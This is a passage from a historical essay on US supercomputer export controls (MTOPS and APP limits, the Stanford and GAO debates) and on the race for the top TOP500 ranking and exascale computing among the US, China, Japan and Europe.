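The reasons officials gave changed as the limits rose. In October 2000 a further *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers. That distinction had rested on the belief that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, which agencies no longer held. Three months later the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) tripled the Tier 3 limit, partly because buyers could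 get high performance by linking ordinary personal computers. The Federal Register (2002) justified the last increase in the table simply by the "widespread availability of computers". Exports to nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes in Tier 3 still needed a licence.

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, but the speed of the fastest machines rose more. If one MTOPS equals one megaflop/s, the limit was about 4% of the leading Linpack score in January 1996 and 3% in March 2002. China and India therefore could not buy a near-frontier machine without a licence during these years, but they could buy several smaller machines, or one that they could later enlarge.

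### The controllability argument

The 1996 limits drew heavily on the Stanford study. Goodman and colleagues argued that a speed limit makes sense only if some important military work is impossible, or much worse, without fast computers; hostile countries have the skills to do that work; and governments can keep those countries from getting the computers.

The third condition was weakening. Traditional Cray computers were easy to track because the company sold few, installed each one itself and sent staff to maintain it. By 1995 Silicon Graphics was selling a machine that held up to 36 ordinary microprocessors, and Cray had one that held 64. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, add processor boards and restart it as a much faster computer. Dealers handled many of the sales, and a second-hand market developed after about two years. Even if the manufacturer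 knew where a machine was, it might not know how many processors the machine contained.

The study used this to set a lower bound for any workable limit at the speed of the fastest computer that governments could not realistically track. It estimated that speed at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. Military uses determined the upper bound. A group of research applications required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational ones, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. A limit between the two bounds would be enforceable and would still restrict computers needed for some military uses.

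The study forecast that the gap below 7,000 would close within about two years, but the government kept the civilian limit for Tier 3 at 7,000 until August 1999.

Goodman and colleagues were more cautious about clusters, which are separate computers joined by a network. The networks of the time were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters therefore did poorly on weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange results, although they did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis. So the study based its lower bound on machines that a customer could enlarge, not on the combined speed of a cluster.

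A sequel by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, tested the same three conditions. It also discussed licensing each computer according to the highest speed it could reach after upgrades. That would have dealt with customers adding processors to a single machine, but not with clusters.

### GAO's objections

GAO found that the 1995 study offered no measurements to support its claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study said tracking became too difficult once enough units were in use, but put that number anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It said the cost of control was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate that cost. It also described only American military uses of fast computers, although the government had asked what other countries could do with them. Its lead author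 told GAO that the necessary data did not exist.

Officials also could not explain the limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in Tier 3, which was well below the level that the study called uncontrollable. In later testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO said it could not assess the 1999 limits because the government had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American companies dominated sales abroad and competed mainly with one another. Their only global rivals were three Japanese makers, whose government had similar controls. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The Commerce Department dismissed the test of foreign availability as a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market.

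The changes quickly reduced the number of licences that the Commerce Department approved, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian, often without the information to do so. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded with a law, implemented by a rule in the Federal Register (1998), that required companies to notify the government before selling computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries.

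The military value of fast computers varied by country. An Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, found that they would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a test ban. A country building its first crude weapon needed only personal computers.

GAO's evidence about foreign suppliers does not rebut the Stanford study's main point, which concerned American machines that customers resold or upgraded. But GAO was right that the study had not shown this happening on any scale. When GAO asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers, they had none. The controllability argument was a forecast in 1995, and stronger evidence for it later came from China.

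### The 2006 formula

By 2006 officials had abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the renamed export office, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old measure overrated cheap processors. It counted arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary chips could by then do quickly for video and sound, and so overstated those chips' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. Officials had considered counting processors or including the speed of memory and networks, but found these alternatives hard to define or too dependent on companies' private data.

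The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only double-precision arithmetic. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, then adds up the results in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of machine delivered on real programs. The United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser, 40-member successor to CoCom, set the limit at 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at a peak of 0.83 teraflop/s and any other machine at 2.5 teraflop/s.

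A worked example shows how few ordinary chips it took to pass this limit. The Bureau expected that by the end of 2007 manufacturers would be selling a server chip, the Itanium, with two cores running at 4 billion cycles a second. An Itanium core can do four double-precision operations per cycle, so

peak speed = 2 × 4 × (4 × 10^9) = 32 gigaflop/s

APP = 0.3 × 0.032 teraflop/s = 0.0096 WT

It would take 79 such chips to exceed 0.75 WT. The Bureau's own figure for the chip is four times higher, at 0.0384 WT, which would reduce the number needed to 20. Either way, a university could buy the chips separately, and each would be far below the limit.

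The Bureau accepted this. It chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors already appeared on the TOP500. It aimed the new limit at custom-built machines, such as vector supercomputers, which buyers could not assemble from parts on the open market. The Bureau also removed low-precision arithmetic from the formula, long before AI made it valuable.

### India's PARAM

India is the best-known example of a country that built its own machines in response to these controls. In the 1980s it asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP, but the US government would approve only a slower, one-processor version for weather forecasting. Goodman and colleagues report that the safeguards on this machine kept other Indian scientists from using it. India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing then designed a series of parallel computers called PARAM. The PARAM 8600, introduced in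 1992, had a peak speed of 1.5 gigaflop/s with 64 processors.

PARAM was probably no faster at forecasting the weather than the Cray that India failed to get, although its peak speed was at least three times the Cray's 400 to 500 megaflop/s. The Earth Simulator's designers later reported that a climate model ran at 1% to 7% of peak speed on microprocessor machines, like PARAM, and at about 30% on vector machines, like the Cray. At those rates, PARAM would have sustained 15 to 105 megaflop/s and the Cray 120 to 150. PARAM also arrived about five years later, by which time the world's leading computers were much faster. Its peak was only 2.5% of the Linpack score that took first place in June 1993.

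The usual account that export denial made India self-reliant is partly true. Goodman and colleagues cite both the export restrictions and the high price of foreign supercomputers as reasons for the programme. But Indian engineers had already built a four-processor computer in 1986. More than 30 PARAM machines were installed in India and abroad, including in Canada, France and Germany, but their processors came from Intel and the British company INMOS. India had learned to connect chips and write software for them, but it still could not make the chips.

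Indian buyers also returned to American machines when the rules allowed it, receiving 19 high-performance computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration illustrated its 1996 rule with the example of a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation that a company could now ship to a civilian customer in India. Two years later, American officials believed that India's PARAM computers ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India had not let them test one.

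PARAM supports the controllability argument. Each of the 64 processors in the 1992 model contributed about 23 megaflop/s, so nine of them exceeded the 195 MTOPS that then defined a supercomputer. In February 1994, Washington raised that limit to 1,500 MTOPS, roughly the peak speed of the 1992 model, which India had been building from imported chips for two years.

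## China and Japan overtake the United States, 2008–2017

The Chinese machine that took first place on the TOP500 in November 2010 ran on imported chips, as India's PARAM had. Its engineers used a design that had put an American weapons laboratory in first place two years earlier. Chinese machines led ten of the fourteen lists from June 2011 to November 2017, while Japanese and American machines led two each.

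### The first petascale machines

Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, was the first computer to pass one petaflop/s on Linpack. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) gives its score as 1.026 petaflop/s, more than twice the 0.478 of second-placed Blue Gene/L. Roadrunner paired ordinary AMD server processors with accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The accelerators were a variant of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. The laboratory's *Roadrunner* puts the cost of the whole project at about $120 million.

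Designers turned to accelerators because of heat. Chip makers sped up processors by raising their clock rate until the mid-2000s, when the chips were running too hot. An ordinary processor also uses much of its area and power for tasks other than arithmetic, such as predicting which instruction will come next. An accelerator leaves out most of the circuitry for those tasks and fills the space with arithmetic units that all do the same operation on different numbers. It is inefficient at running code that branches often, so an ordinary processor runs those parts and sends the large blocks of arithmetic to the accelerator.

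Roadrunner's accelerators supplied 1,330 teraflop/s of its theoretical peak and its AMD processors only 44, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory fact sheet. The machine drew 2.35 megawatts, almost the same as Blue Gene/L.

Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge, used no accelerators. It came within 5% of Roadrunner in November 2008 and passed it a year later, after Oak Ridge replaced its four-core processors with six-core ones. DOE Pulse's *Jaguar ranked world's fastest supercomputer* (2009) reports that the upgrade cost $19.9 million, funded by that year's economic stimulus law. TOP500's *November 2009* (2009) lists Jaguar at 1.759 petaflop/s and 6.95 megawatts, so it used three times Roadrunner's power to run 1.7 times as fast.

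The table lists every machine that held first place in this period. The margin is the machine's score divided by the second-placed machine's score on the first list it led.

| First on the lists of | Machine and home | Linpack, petaflop/s | Margin | Approximate cost | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 to June 2009 | Roadrunner, Los Alamos, US | 1.03, later 1.11 | 2.1 | $120 million | American (AMD, IBM) |
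| November 2009 to June 2010 | Jaguar, Oak Ridge, US | 1.76 | 1.7 | $19.9 million for the last upgrade | American (AMD) |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A, Tianjin, China | 2.57 | 1.5 | $88 million | American (Intel, Nvidia) |
| June and November 2011 | K computer, Kobe, Japan | 8.16, later 10.51 | 3.2 | $1.4 billion, with building and software | Japanese (Fujitsu) |
| June 2012 | Sequoia, Lawrence Livermore, US | 16.32 | 1.6 | Not known | American (IBM) |
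| November 2012 | Titan, Oak Ridge, US | 17.59 | 1.1 | $100 million | American (AMD, Nvidia) |
| June 2013 to November 2015 | Tianhe-2, Guangzhou, China | 33.86 | 1.9 | $390 million | American (Intel) |
| June 2016 to November 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight, Wuxi, China | 93.01 | 2.7 | $280 million, with building and software | Chinese (ShenWei) |

### Tianhe-1A and the programme behind it

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to both the defence and education ministries, entered the top five in November 2009 with Tianhe-1. The machine combined Intel server processors with AMD graphics chips from the Radeon HD 4870 series, which AMD sold mainly to gamers. Its theoretical peak was 1,206 teraflop/s. Even at the lower of the two weights in the 2006 export formula, that comes to about 362 weighted teraflops, some 480 times the limit Washington set that year. A military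 university had assembled one of the world's fastest computers from parts on general sale, which was the evidence the controllability argument had lacked in 1995.

Connecting the parts was harder than buying them. Tianhe-1 reached only 47% of its theoretical peak on Linpack. For Tianhe-1A, NUDT switched to Nvidia's accelerators and linked the nodes with a network of its own design. The new machine was 46% faster than Jaguar.

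Much of the money came from the 863 Program, a research plan of China's science ministry named after its founding date, March 1986. According to *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016), the program supported all three Chinese machines in the table. *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (Tsay, 2013) reports that China planned to spend 4 billion yuan (about $650 million) on supercomputing between 2011 and 2015, with 60% coming from the science ministry and the rest from local governments.

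Cities and provinces paid because they wanted the machines for their own industries. The city of Wuxi runs its centre with Jiangsu Province and Tsinghua University, and the centre is meant to help companies in the region as well as national research. Lu (2015), from NUDT, lists six national centres, in Tianjin, Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi.

Three rival teams supplied these centres. NUDT had built China's first supercomputer, the 100-megaflop/s Yinhe-1, in 1983. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology designed the Sunway machines around its own ShenWei processors. The Chinese Academy of Sciences worked with the manufacturer Dawning, later renamed Sugon, whose Shenzhen machine ranked second in June 2010. Because China had several teams, it was protected if any one of them failed. When the United States blocked Intel in 2015 from supplying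 chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, the Sunway team was already developing a larger machine.

### Japan asks whether it has to be first

Japan began planning the K computer in 2006, aiming to reach 10 petaflop/s and regain first place. Its name comes from *kei*, the Japanese word for 10^16. The original design combined vector processors from NEC and Hitachi with more conventional ones from Fujitsu. NEC withdrew in May 2009 because of the manufacturing cost, Hitachi left with it, and the project continued with only Fujitsu's processors.

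That autumn a new government, which had promised to cut wasteful spending, called officials to public hearings on hundreds of programmes. On 13 November Renho, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked why the computer had to be the fastest in the world and what was wrong with being second. Panel members also doubted the value of a short-lived lead. They recommended cutting the computer's budget for the next year almost to nothing.

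Scientists were furious, and several Nobel laureates protested in public, including Ryoji Noyori, president of RIKEN, the state research institute that would run the machine. In December the government gave the project about 23 billion of the 27 billion yen requested.

The K computer took first place in June 2011, before it was complete, with more than three times Tianhe-1A's score. In November the finished machine reached 10.51 petaflop/s, 93% of its theoretical peak. Japan had designed the processor and the network, although the processor's instruction set came from the American company Sun Microsystems.

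Renho's question was a good one, because Sequoia passed the K computer in June 2012, three months before the Japanese machine opened for general use. Most of the researchers for whom Japan built it therefore never used it while it was the world's fastest. But the scientists were right about the machine's value. In November 2016, more than five years after its debut, the K computer came first in the sparse-matrix ranking of HPCG (2016), even though its Linpack score was about a ninth of the leader's.

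Japan's K computer was also very expensive. It cost about 112 billion yen in total, roughly 14 times the reported cost of Titan, which was faster. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Japan's figure includes a new building and software, while Titan used commercial chips and reused Jaguar's cabinets.

### A year of American leadership, then Tianhe-2

The two American machines that led in 2012 had different designs. Sequoia, built for nuclear weapons work at Livermore, extended IBM's Blue Gene line and used almost 1.6 million slow, efficient cores without accelerators. Titan, built for civilian science, paired each AMD processor with an Nvidia graphics chip. Their Linpack scores were within 8% of each other and each machine drew about 8 megawatts, so neither design had a clear advantage on that benchmark.

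Tianhe-2 nearly doubled Titan's score in June 2013. TOP500 (2013) called its appearance a surprise, two years earlier than expected. Each of its 16,000 nodes held two Intel processors and three Intel accelerators, so NUDT had bought 80,000 Intel chips. TOP500's *Highlights* (2013) lists the Chinese parts as the network, the operating system, the software tools and the front-end processors, which receive jobs from users but don't add to the computing speed.

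Tsay considered the network the most innovative of these parts, but saw little progress towards Chinese processors. Experts at the San Diego Supercomputer Center told Tsay that American companies could match the machine if someone paid them. IBM had said much the same about the Earth Simulator. Tianhe-2 cost nearly four times as much as Titan and was about twice as fast.

The same article describes a shortage of software. Programs have to be rewritten before they can use so many processors. One professor of automobile engineering at Tsinghua University compared designing cars on Tianhe-2 to chasing a chicken with an axe. Less than a tenth of Chinese supercomputing money went to applications. The 863 Program's call for proposals offered 10 million yuan for each of eight fields, including aircraft design and drug research, and another 20 million for general methods. The total was 100 million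 yuan, compared with 2.4 billion for Tianhe-2.

### TaihuLight's 260-core processor

Sunway TaihuLight was the first top-ranked Chinese supercomputer to run on Chinese processors. Its predecessor, the Sunway BlueLight of 2011, used a 16-core ShenWei chip with a peak of about 140 gigaflop/s. TaihuLight's SW26010 chip has 260 cores and a peak of 3.06 teraflop/s, about 22 times as much. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) mentions speculation that the ShenWei design descends from the Alpha, an American processor of the 1990s.

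The chip combines the jobs of an ordinary processor and an accelerator, which Titan and Tianhe-2 had put on separate chips. It has four groups of cores. In each group, one management core handles communication and the irregular parts of a program, and 64 small cores in an eight-by-eight grid do most of the arithmetic. A small core can complete eight double-precision operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.45 billion cycles a second, so

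256 small cores × 8 × (1.45 × 10^9) = 2.97 teraflop/s

The four management cores provide the remaining 0.09. The machine has 40,960 nodes with one chip each, giving it a peak of 125 petaflop/s.

The designers saved space and power on memory. An ordinary processor automatically keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small fast store on the chip. Each small core has a 64-kilobyte scratchpad instead of a data cache, and the programmer usually has to decide what to put in it and when. Main memory delivers 136.5 gigabytes a second to each chip, so a program has to do about 22 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy. Typical programs do between one and ten, according to John Goodacre of the University of Manchester (Courtland 2016, *China inches toward the exascale*).

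When the chip adds two long lists of double-precision numbers, each addition moves 24 bytes, because the chip reads two eight-byte numbers and writes one. At 136.5 gigabytes a second, it can do at most 5.7 billion additions a second, about 0.2% of its peak. Linpack is largely unaffected by this bandwidth limit because it reuses the numbers it fetches.

Dongarra's *International HPC Activities* puts the cost of TaihuLight at 1.8 billion yuan. That is less than Tianhe-2 cost, and TaihuLight was almost three times as fast, but the figure probably leaves out much of the cost of designing the chip, which a separate national programme supported.

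### Was it built for the ranking?

Critics of TaihuLight pointed to the difference between its Linpack and HPCG results. *HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) gives the scores below for the top five machines on the June 2016 list.

| Machine | Linpack, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as share of theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | 93.01 | 0.371 | 0.3% |
| Tianhe-2 | 33.86 | 0.580 | 1.1% |
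| Titan | 17.59 | 0.322 | 1.2% |
| Sequoia | 17.17 | 0.330 | 1.6% |
| K computer | 10.51 | 0.554 | 4.9% |

TaihuLight, the world's fastest computer, was therefore slower on memory-limited calculations than Tianhe-2, which it had replaced, and Japan's K computer from 2011. It also had slightly less memory than the K computer, at 1.3 petabytes against 1.4. TaihuLight was about three times as energy-efficient as Tianhe-2 on Linpack, partly because it had so little memory. Feldman observed that a more reasonable amount would have drawn more power.

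Dongarra had reservations about the design too, but concluded that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine". He cited the 2016 finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for scientific supercomputing. Three of the six had run their programs on TaihuLight. Two of these programs simulated ocean waves and the way mixed materials separate. Dongarra told SC16 (2016), the conference that hosts the award, that they sustained 30 to 40 petaflop/s. That was between a quarter and a third of the theoretical peak, far above the HPCG result.

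The third program, a model of the atmosphere, ran at only about 1.5 petaflop/s in June and nearly 8 by November. Its FLOP/s rate was low because it used an implicit method, which solves equations linking all the model's cells of air at once. An explicit method works out each cell's next state directly from the current state of its neighbours, which is fast but stable only if the time steps are very short. The implicit method requires more communication between processors but allows much longer steps, so a simulation can finish sooner at a lower FLOP/s rate. SC16 (2016) announced that the program's 12-member Chinese team had won the prize. In 2017 the prize went to another TaihuLight program, which simulated an earthquake.

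The prizes rebut the claim that the machine was useless for science, but the teams had to work hard for these results. Dongarra's slides describe a climate model that grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000 as ten people adapted it. Unadapted programs typically ran only on the management cores, which supply 3% of the chip's speed. By September 2016, six of the 35 applications on the machine used all of its capacity. For a scientist with an existing program and no specialist help, the K computer could easily have been the better choice.

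### More listed systems than the United States

In June 2016 China also passed the United States in the number of systems on the TOP500, by 168 to 165. A year earlier, China had 37 systems and the United States had 233. The TOP500 first published China's June 2016 figure as 167, and *Highlights* (2016) for November gives the corrected number.

Most of that growth came from outside national laboratories. Feldman (2016), in *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy*, attributes the surge partly to internet service providers and unnamed companies that ran Linpack on their own clusters. Many of these clusters were probably not used for scientific computing. American companies had also entered some such clusters. The Next Platform's *China Topples United States As Top Supercomputer User* (2016) explains that the Chinese entries pushed others off the list. The American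 total could therefore fall even if every American machine stayed in use.

The processors in these clusters were also mostly American. In November 2015, American companies had designed the chips in 108 of China's 109 listed systems, so the number of systems is poor evidence of national capability. China and the United States tied at 171 systems each in November 2016, and a year later China led by 202 to 143.

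While the number of Chinese systems grew, fewer countries had a machine near the frontier. TaihuLight's score raised the threshold for being near the frontier to 9.3 petaflop/s, and only five machines met it, all in China, the United States or Japan. If Tianhe-2 had still been first, the threshold would have been 3.4 petaflop/s, and machines in Switzerland, Germany, France and Saudi Arabia would also have met it. The Earth Simulator had similarly reduced the number of countries near the frontier in 2002.

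## The race to exascale, 2015–2025

Sunway TaihuLight drew about 15 megawatts to reach 0.093 exaflop/s. An exascale machine of the same design would have needed about 165 megawatts, more than any computing centre of the time could supply. The United States, Japan, China and Europe set out to build machines much faster than TaihuLight that would need far less than 165 megawatts.

### Why power was the main obstacle

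In 2007 DARPA asked Peter Kogge, an American computer engineer, to lead a group of experts studying whether an exascale machine was possible by 2015. The machine had to draw no more than 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks. The group reported in September 2008 that current trends were "insufficient" to reach exascale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*.

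The power limit translates directly into an energy budget for each operation:

20 × 10^6 watts / 10^18 FLOP/s = 20 × 10^-12 joules, or 20 picojoules

*The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) explained why it was so hard to limit the power an exascale machine would need. At the time of the study, the arithmetic for each operation took about 70 picojoules, and engineers expected to cut that to between 5 and 10. But each operation also moves almost 200 bits to and from memory, often several times and sometimes between racks. Including that traffic, Kogge's group expected a conventional design to use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015, so an exascale machine would need 1 to 10 gigawatts.

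The group therefore started from scratch. Bill Dally, who later became Nvidia's chief scientist, sketched a chip with 742 simple cores and 16 memory chips attached directly to it. It would run at half the usual voltage, which saves a lot of power because power rises with the square of the voltage. Each chip would do about 4.5 teraflop/s, and 384 of them would fit in a rack, so an exaflop/s would take 583 racks. The design still needed 67 megawatts, assuming programs would rarely fetch data from distant memory, and a later study put the figure nearer 500 megawatts.

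The Energy Department adopted the same 20-megawatt limit but set a target date of about 2020. It asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to review the plan. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) judged that a machine with a theoretical peak of one exaflop/s was likely within six to ten years, but that it would be short of memory. Designers had traditionally aimed for one byte of memory for every flop/s. At 2013 prices, that much memory would have cost $5 billion, while the department usually spent $100 million to $200 million on a whole machine.

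JASON also expected that programmers would have to manage about a billion simultaneous threads of calculation, on hardware that would fail every few tens of minutes unless it was carefully engineered. It advised the department to drop the 2020 target date and first build smaller machines with more memory for their size.

### What the finished machines draw

The table uses the scores and power figures in TOP500 (2025), with the sparse-matrix results from HPCG.

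| Machine | Linpack, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Megawatts per exaflop/s | HPCG as share of theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 | 0.7% |
| Aurora, US | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 | No result |
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.442 | 29.9 | 67.6 | 3.0% |

Only JUPITER draws less than 20 megawatts in total, but El Capitan and Frontier also meet the target of 20 megawatts per exaflop. Aurora misses it because its Linpack speed is barely half its theoretical peak.

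Engineers reached exascale with fewer and much larger chips than the experts had expected. The design from Kogge's group needed about 224,000 processors for one exaflop/s, while El Capitan has about 45,000 and a peak of 2.8 exaflop/s. JASON expected at least 100,000 nodes, and Frontier has 9,604. Frontier's makers also stacked memory right beside the processors, as Dally had suggested, to shorten the distance data travelled.

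JASON's warning about memory proved correct. Frontier is 129 times as fast as Japan's K computer on Linpack but only about 25 times as fast on HPCG. Progress in Linpack scores slowed too. The top score took 11 years to rise from a teraflop/s to a petaflop/s, then 14 to reach a listed exaflop/s. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* estimates that the largest machine of November 2025 would have had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s if the old trend had continued.

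### The American programme

In July 2015 President Barack Obama signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative. The order required federal agencies to speed up delivery of an exascale system that would run real applications about 100 times as fast as the 10-petaflop/s machines of the day. It set no Linpack target and provided no funding.

The Energy Department started the Exascale Computing Project the following year and had spent about $1.8 billion on it when it ended in 2024. Most of that money paid for scientific applications and the software they run on, and $258 million went to six American companies for research on chips and systems. Separate contracts for the machines themselves, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, came to about $1.7 billion, so the United States spent nearly as much on software as on hardware. China had spent less than a tenth of its supercomputing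 money on applications in the years of Tianhe-2.

| Machine and home | Main suppliers | Approximate cost | Planned for | Reached the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Kobe | Fujitsu | 130 billion yen ($1.2 billion), with development | 2020 | June 2020 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Cray, AMD | $600 million | 2021 | June 2022 |
| Aurora, Argonne | Intel, Cray | $500 million | 2018, then 2021 | November 2023 in part, exascale in June 2024 |
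| El Capitan, Livermore | Cray, AMD | $600 million | Late 2022 | November 2024 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | Eviden, Nvidia | €500 million, with running costs | 2024 | June 2025 in part, exascale in November 2025 |

While these machines were still being planned, the United States regained first place with Summit, an Oak Ridge system with IBM processors and Nvidia accelerators. Summit led from June 2018 to November 2019 and reached 149 petaflop/s.

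Aurora was supposed to come next. In April 2015 the Energy Department ordered the 180-petaflop/s machine from Intel for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, with delivery due in 2018. It was to use a successor to the Intel accelerators in Tianhe-2, but Intel abandoned that chip in 2017. The department then changed the order to an exascale machine for 2021. Intel also had trouble manufacturing the new accelerator, and Aurora passed one exaflop/s only in 2024 and never ranked first.

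In 2019 the department also ordered two machines with AMD rather than Intel chips, Frontier and El Capitan, from Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought that year. Frontier missed the November 2021 list during a worldwide chip shortage. It took first place in mid-2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's exascale supercomputer goes up against US Frontier for Gordon Bell Prize*. El Capitan, built for nuclear weapons work, replaced it in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s and stayed first until China's LineShine appeared in 2026.

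### Fugaku

Japan's RIKEN institute and Fujitsu designed Fugaku to run scientific programs up to 100 times as fast as the K computer, rather than to reach an exaflop/s on Linpack. Each of its 158,976 Fujitsu chips combines 48 general-purpose cores with fast stacked memory. Fugaku has no accelerators, so scientists could move existing programs to it without splitting them between two kinds of processor.

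Fugaku entered the list in June 2020 with 416 petaflop/s, nearly three times Summit's score, and led four lists in a row. On the mixed-precision benchmark it scored 1.4 exaflop/s, the first result above one exaflop/s on any of these tests.

Fugaku cost about twice as much as Frontier and reached a third of its Linpack score, though Fugaku's cost includes developing a new processor. Fugaku does better than Frontier on programs limited by memory. It was still ahead in TOP500's June 2026 ranking on HPCG, a benchmark that represents such programs, where Frontier scored 14.05 petaflop/s.

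### EuroHPC and JUPITER

European governments bought their largest machines separately until 2018, when the European Union and most of its members set up a joint fund, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Under its 2021 rules, the fund expected to spend about €7 billion by 2027. It typically pays up to half the cost of a large machine, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. Researchers across Europe share the computing time. The fund later also began to pay for AI sites.

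EuroHPC paid half of JUPITER's €500 million cost. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where the Jülich research centre is, split the other half. A partial machine scored 0.793 exaflop/s in June 2025. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* reports that the complete machine reached 1.000 exaflop/s that November. It was the first exascale machine outside the United States on the TOP500 list.

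The French company Eviden built JUPITER, but Nvidia supplied both its main processors and its accelerators. The planners had intended a smaller second part of the machine to run on Rhea, a processor from the French company SiPearl, but Rhea was not ready when the main part opened.

The joint fund did more to increase the number of countries near the frontier than to win first place. Frontier's debut in June 2022 raised the threshold to 110 petaflop/s, and only the United States, Japan and Finland had a listed machine above it. EuroHPC had bought the Finnish machine, LUMI. By November 2025 the threshold was 181 petaflop/s, and the top ten alone included machines in six countries. Three of those ten machines, in Germany, Finland and Italy, were EuroHPC's.

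### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

In 2018 China had three prototypes for an exascale machine, from the same three teams that had supplied its earlier supercomputers: the Sunway group, the military university NUDT and the manufacturer Sugon. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* gives 2020 as the target for at least one full machine. China had an easier goal than other countries, according to TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*, because it aimed for one exaflop/s of theoretical peak performance rather than Linpack performance. It also aimed for an efficiency of 30 gigaflop/s per watt, which allows about 33 megawatts per exaflop/s.

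Sugon's machine depended on a Chinese processor based on AMD's designs. The same TOP500 article on the third prototype warned that the US government could wreck the plan by cutting off the licence to those designs. In 2019 the Commerce Department put AMD's Chinese joint-venture partner on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Sugon had planned a two-exaflop/s machine for Shenzhen in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, but by late 2021 specialists expected a delay.

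The other two teams appear to have succeeded. In October 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that the Sunway machine, OceanLight, and NUDT's Tianhe-3 had both passed one exaflop/s on Linpack that March. The date is within the window that TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* gives for the full Sunway machine, and about 14 months before Frontier's result. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* notes that the report relied on a single unnamed American source. A contact at a Chinese computing centre had also told The Next Platform about the tests off the record in April.

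Better evidence for OceanLight soon followed in scientific papers. One won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum computer, and The Next Platform observed that no other winning machine had been missing from the TOP500. *New Sunway*, a page of technical notes on the website of the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, collects the hardware details. Each processor has 384 small cores that can do 16 double-precision operations per cycle at 2.25 billion cycles a second, so

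384 × 16 × (2.25 × 10^9) = 13.8 teraflop/s

With 107,520 such chips, the machine's peak is 1.49 exaflop/s. That is 12 times TaihuLight's peak, from 2.6 times as many chips, each 4.5 times as fast. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* explains that the designers did this with a manufacturing process well behind the most advanced. The drawback was high power consumption, which Tom's Hardware put at about 35 megawatts for one of the two Chinese machines.

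Outside estimates of the two machines differ:

| Estimate, in exaflop/s | OceanLight, Linpack | OceanLight, peak | Tianhe-3, Linpack | Tianhe-3, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Kahaner, November 2021 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| The Next Platform, later | 1.22 | 1.5 | 1.57 | 2.05 |

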